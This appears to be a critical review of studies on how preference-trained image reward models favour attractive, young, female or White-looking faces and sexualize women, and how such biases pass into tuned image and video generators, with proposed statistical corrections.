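| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 0.31 at most | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | 0.27 at most | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

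All the models that take a caption received "a photo of a face". When a language model wrote a more detailed caption for each image, the correlation with attractiveness usually weakened, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

An edit towards "attractive" may also make a face younger or its skin smoother, so the team checked the result on unedited photographs. They used only HPSv3, because the other preference models were trained only on generated images. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, both on CelebA-HQ and on a second collection with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in HPSv3's scores for real faces, a modest share that editing flaws cannot explain.

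### Whether the raters are responsible

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor learned from people's ratings of single images, yet Mannering and colleagues use it and CLIP as controls "*not* trained on human preference data". According to a summary in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026; not the Xu who led ImageReward), the raters were mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and they mostly judged photographs. An audit of the predictor, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), concludes that its scores reflect "imperial, realist, and male aesthetic sensibilities". The predictor's weak response to attractiveness therefore can't show that human judgments cause the bias, and instead suggests that some human ratings don't produce it.

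CLIP is a better control because several of the preference models, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, started as copies of it, so any differences in their behaviour were learned from preference data. But those data reflect the images raters were shown as well as the raters' preferences. Malformed generated faces are usually unattractive too, so a rater who cared only about defects would still tend to choose the more attractive face. A reward model could learn to favour attractiveness from such choices even if the raters showed no halo effect.

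ImageReward's low correlation is also hard to interpret. Mannering and colleagues suggest that its raters may have focused on quality because of their instructions and the grading they did before ranking. But ImageReward is also built on a different network, BLIP rather than CLIP, and learned from different images and people. Squaring the correlations shows that edits towards "attractive" account for 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores and 9% in ImageReward's. A change in wording that reduced people's bias by a quarter seems too small to explain this fivefold difference, although the two experiments use different measures.

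A direct test would be to give two groups of raters the same pairs of faces with different instructions, then train a separate copy of the same network on each group's votes. Any difference between the two reward models would come from the wording of the instructions.

### Faces after tuning

The bias also appears in generators tuned with these reward models. Mannering and colleagues tuned SD1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. Both times, they adjusted the generator directly to raise the score, as ReFL does. After each of three passes through the training data, they generated 5,000 images and estimated their attractiveness with a network trained on labelled photographs. Attractiveness tended to rise in both generators, and the faces became younger and more often female.

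Tuning changes the generator permanently, but a reward model can also steer a single picture. *ReNO* (2024) introduced a method for generators that turn random noise into a picture in one step. It leaves the generator alone and adjusts the noise:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × reward].

The gradient is the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest, and η sets the step size. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ sets the reward's weight. The procedure takes 10 to 50 rounds, or 20 to 50 seconds per picture, and can improve scores on tests of prompt following by more than 20%.

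Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO for 20 rounds with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted attractiveness of the pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with the generator SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 received the prompt with each picture, yet its scores rose as the pictures moved away from what the prompt asked for.

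This is strong evidence that optimizing HPSv2.1 can override an explicit request. It doesn't show how much of the change comes from human preferences, because the team didn't repeat the test with CLIP as the reward. The attractiveness predictor also matched the labels on only 81% of the photographs held back for testing, but an average change of 0.72 is far too large to be a small measurement error.

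In a smaller test, the team used PixArt-α and 100 pictures for each of three prompts: an unattractive face, a face, and an attractive face. Attractiveness rose for all three. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three from female to male.

### Correcting the score

The proposed remedy adjusts the reward model's output without retraining it. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

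S + β₀A + β₁.

The two β values minimize the squared change in the scores plus a penalty on the mutual information between A and the corrected score. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and is zero when the two are independent. The team fitted the values on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on 9,000 more.

Across four reward models and five generators, the correlation between score and attractiveness originally ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and fell to between −0.01 and 0.11. The original correlations are much lower than those for the edited photographs because prompts and picture quality also vary among ordinary outputs. A weak correlation can still matter in tuning, which repeatedly pushes every picture towards higher scores.

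Removing the effect of attractiveness from the scores also removes some of the penalty for defects such as misplaced eyes, which make a face less attractive as well as less faithful. Mannering and colleagues didn't tune a generator with the corrected scores or ask people to compare the results. They acknowledge that their method inherits the predictor's biases and doesn't correct the preference data.

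### Perceived race and sexualization

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO to test what else changes when a picture's score rises. In one experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The generators mostly produce a narrow range of people from such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would yield, for example, a Black female doctor. They then ran ReNO for 100 rounds and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed.

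To classify race, they used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. CLIP turned the portraits into lists of numbers, and the researchers averaged these for each of eight groups. A generated picture counted as belonging to the group whose average it most resembled. These are the shares of pictures that changed from non-White to White:

| Reward | Changed to White |
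|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who looked White in the starting pictures almost always still looked White in the final ones. When the researchers minimized the reward instead of maximizing it, people of other races kept their apparent race more often.

The reversed test helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would return the picture to the generator's default, which might happen because the researchers had to search for noise that gave unusual results. If that were the full explanation, lowering the reward should have had the same effect as raising it. A remaining weakness is that CLIP both guided the search for the starting noise and classified the results. It may have classified some starting pictures as showing a Black doctor because of faint patterns that people wouldn't notice, and optimization could easily erase those patterns.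 Human judgments of the pictures before and after optimization would settle this.

A second experiment used prompts that specified gender, such as a "full body photo of a female person" riding a bike or holding a book. With PickScore as the reward, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and by 7 for men. Such classifiers may flag women more readily, so the researchers also measured exposed skin as a share of the visible person. It increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding more convincing than either result would be alone.

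### Scores for matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of images designed to show similar scenes with people of different race and gender. For each reward model, dataset and prompt, they fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error.

β₂ is the gender difference in score, and β₃ shows whether that difference depends on race. If the images differed in nothing else and the reward model judged only quality, all three effects would be close to zero.

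On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences named an occupation. The scores tended to favour men in occupations where most US workers are men, and women where most are women. The many exceptions were all mostly female occupations in which men scored higher.

HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". This fits the noise experiment, because raising the score would then move a picture towards a White person whatever the prompt described.

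### Which effects can come from raters

A reward model's bias can come from the network it was initialized from, the images in the preference pairs, or the raters' choices. CLIP was trained without preference labels, so its results indicate how much bias can arise without raters.

Occupational stereotypes can clearly arise without raters. The five models averaged 27.4 occupations out of 30, so each must have had at least 17. Occupations therefore made up more than half the list even for CLIP and for VQAScore, which estimates whether an image matches its prompt. Some of the drift towards White faces can also arise without raters, since CLIP produced it in 36% of cases. CLIP also changed 26% of apparent women into men, compared with 39% for ImageReward.

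HPSv2 started as a copy of CLIP, so the extra 53 percentage points of racial drift are the result most likely to reflect preference training. The comparison is still rough, because the experiment multiplied HPSv2's reward by 5 and CLIP's by 0.01 to allow for their different scales, and nobody has shown that this made the two rewards equally strong. ImageReward started from BLIP, so its baseline should be BLIP before preference training, which the audit didn't include.

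The sexualization of women may come more from Pick-a-Pic's users, whose choices trained PickScore. Pick-a-Pic banned sexual content, but Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. However, optimizing one generator with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor also led to more flagged pictures of women than of men, and Pick-a-Pic's users can't be responsible for that result.

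### Skin lightness in real photographs

Xu's audit seems at first to contradict these findings. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces and 54 faces generated by SDXL and made the skin lighter or darker by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale, changing nothing else.

To see how a scorer would affect selection, Xu picked the highest-scoring of four candidate images and compared its skin tone with that of a random pick. The table gives the average shift in degrees on a dermatological scale, where 26 degrees is about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types:

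| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 26.1 darker | 0.2 lighter (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | 14.3 darker | 4.3 lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2 darker | 3.2 darker |
| ImageReward | 0.2 darker (not significant) | 1.3 darker (not significant) |

The LAION predictor appeared to strongly favour dark skin when tested on generated faces. On real photographs, that effect disappeared, HPSv2's skin-tone effect reversed, and PickScore's shrank. Xu attributes the difference to SDXL, which changes lighting and other details along with skin tone.

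For real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores to photographs close to the original and lower scores to both lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores by a similar amount, so both models seem to penalize the alteration itself. The exception was that PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs. Blur smooths the skin, which may partly explain why PickScore responds so strongly to edits towards "attractive".

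The two audits measure different things. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare people who differ in facial features and hair as well as skin, while Xu alters one property of one photograph. Lightening a Black man's skin by 15 points doesn't produce a picture of a White man, so a model could ignore small changes in lightness and still rank White faces first. Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the racial rankings. Abdel Magid and colleagues had rejected skin tone as a measure of race because it depends too much on lighting.

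But Xu's comparison raises a doubt about the rankings. They rest on synthetic images, and the generator may have drawn some groups better than others. A simple check would be to score the portraits in the Chicago Face Database, which Abdel Magid and colleagues already had. Until someone does this, the evidence for attractiveness bias is stronger in one respect, because for HPSv3 the bias also appears in real photographs.

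### Gender from preference pairs to video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender and ethnicity bias from preference pairs through reward models into a video generator. The researchers looked for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, but women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

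These counts are weak evidence of a bias. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about 48% of the time. On ethnicity, Cai and colleagues describe White people's 43% share in HPDv2 as a strong preference, but raters can only choose from the images they see. Measuring a preference requires comparing that share with how often White people appeared in all the images.

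The reward models give clearer results. Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women in 42 activities and used reward models to score them against prompts that mentioned only a "person". They then tuned a video generator with each reward model. In the table, the score gap is in standard deviations, and a positive gap means images of men scored higher. The share of men is calculated from the study's published measure of gender balance.

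| Reward model used in tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained on labels where the man always wins | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on labels where the woman always wins | −0.74 | 65% |

CLIP's gap was −0.07. HPSv2's gap was significantly different, but those of HPSv2.1 and PickScore were not. So only HPSv2 offers good evidence that preference training changed how a reward model scores men and women.

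The last two rows come from the most informative experiment. Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. They trained one reward model on labels that favoured the man in every pair, and a second on the reversed labels. The gendered pairs contained the same images both times, so the labels alone caused the difference between the models, which carried through to the videos. Real raters are never this consistent, so the experiment shows that bias in labels can reach the videos, but not how much of it does in practice.

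The size of a reward model's bias doesn't predict its effect well. HPSv2.1 is nearly neutral, yet it reduced the share of men more than the model trained always to favour women. The nearly neutral models greatly weakened the existing male majority, which Cai and colleagues had expected a neutral reward to reinforce. Something other than a gender preference must be contributing, perhaps the scores for style or lighting. Tuning the same generator with CLIP would show how much of the change happens without any preference data.

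The published figures for ethnicity are misleading. Cai and colleagues define overrepresentation as a group's share minus one seventh, because they consider seven groups, but their numbers add up only if they instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared in each generator's videos. With that corrected, White people made up 89% of the people in the original videos, 87% after tuning with HPSv2, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. HPSv2.1 therefore seems to have slightly increased the dominance of White people, although the study reports that it reduced it. None of the changes in overall ethnic diversity was statistically significant.

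### Why more votes don't remove a shared bias

Suppose raters respond to fidelity and attractiveness together. If image A is better than image B by q in fidelity and by a in attractiveness, and b is the weight that raters give to looks, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q + ba).

With enough votes, the observed share settles at this value, but a developer who wants fidelity needs sigmoid(q). Collecting more votes can't remove the difference, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of votes.

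Suppose image A is more faithful than image B, with q = 0.5, so that A would get 62% of the votes on fidelity alone. If B's more attractive face gives it an advantage of 0.71, equivalent to the 124 Elo points in the simulation, A's share falls to sigmoid(−0.21), or 45%. A single vote then gives the wrong label 55% of the time, the majority of 19 votes 67% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 85% of the time. Random flips, by contrast, would leave A ahead as long as they affected fewer than half of the labels.

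Recruiting different people helps only if their leaning is different. Changing the task has better prospects, because it can reduce b or a directly.

The wording of the question affects b. Asking raters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference seems to remove about a quarter of the effect and adds almost no work. Grading fidelity before making an overall choice, as ImageRewardDB's raters did, may help further, but nobody has tested that step separately. Participants in the face study who took longer showed less bias, though this result wasn't statistically significant.

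**The choice of pairs** affects a. Two images of the same face, one with a defect, differ much less in attractiveness than images of two different people. A developer could also estimate b from pairs of real photographs, where fidelity is roughly equal. The training procedure could then include the term ba when fitting the votes and omit it when scoring new images. This requires attractiveness grades from people who didn't cast the votes.

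Developers can use **mirrored pairs** for traits that shouldn't affect an image's score. If a prompt doesn't mention gender, they can include otherwise similar pairs of images, with the man winning half and the woman winning half. The loss is then lowest when neither gender scores higher on average. Cai and colleagues' reversed labels show that reward models respond strongly to this kind of data, although the researchers never trained a balanced version. They also warn that the right balance for a generator's output isn't a technical question, and advise developers to consult the communities it affects.
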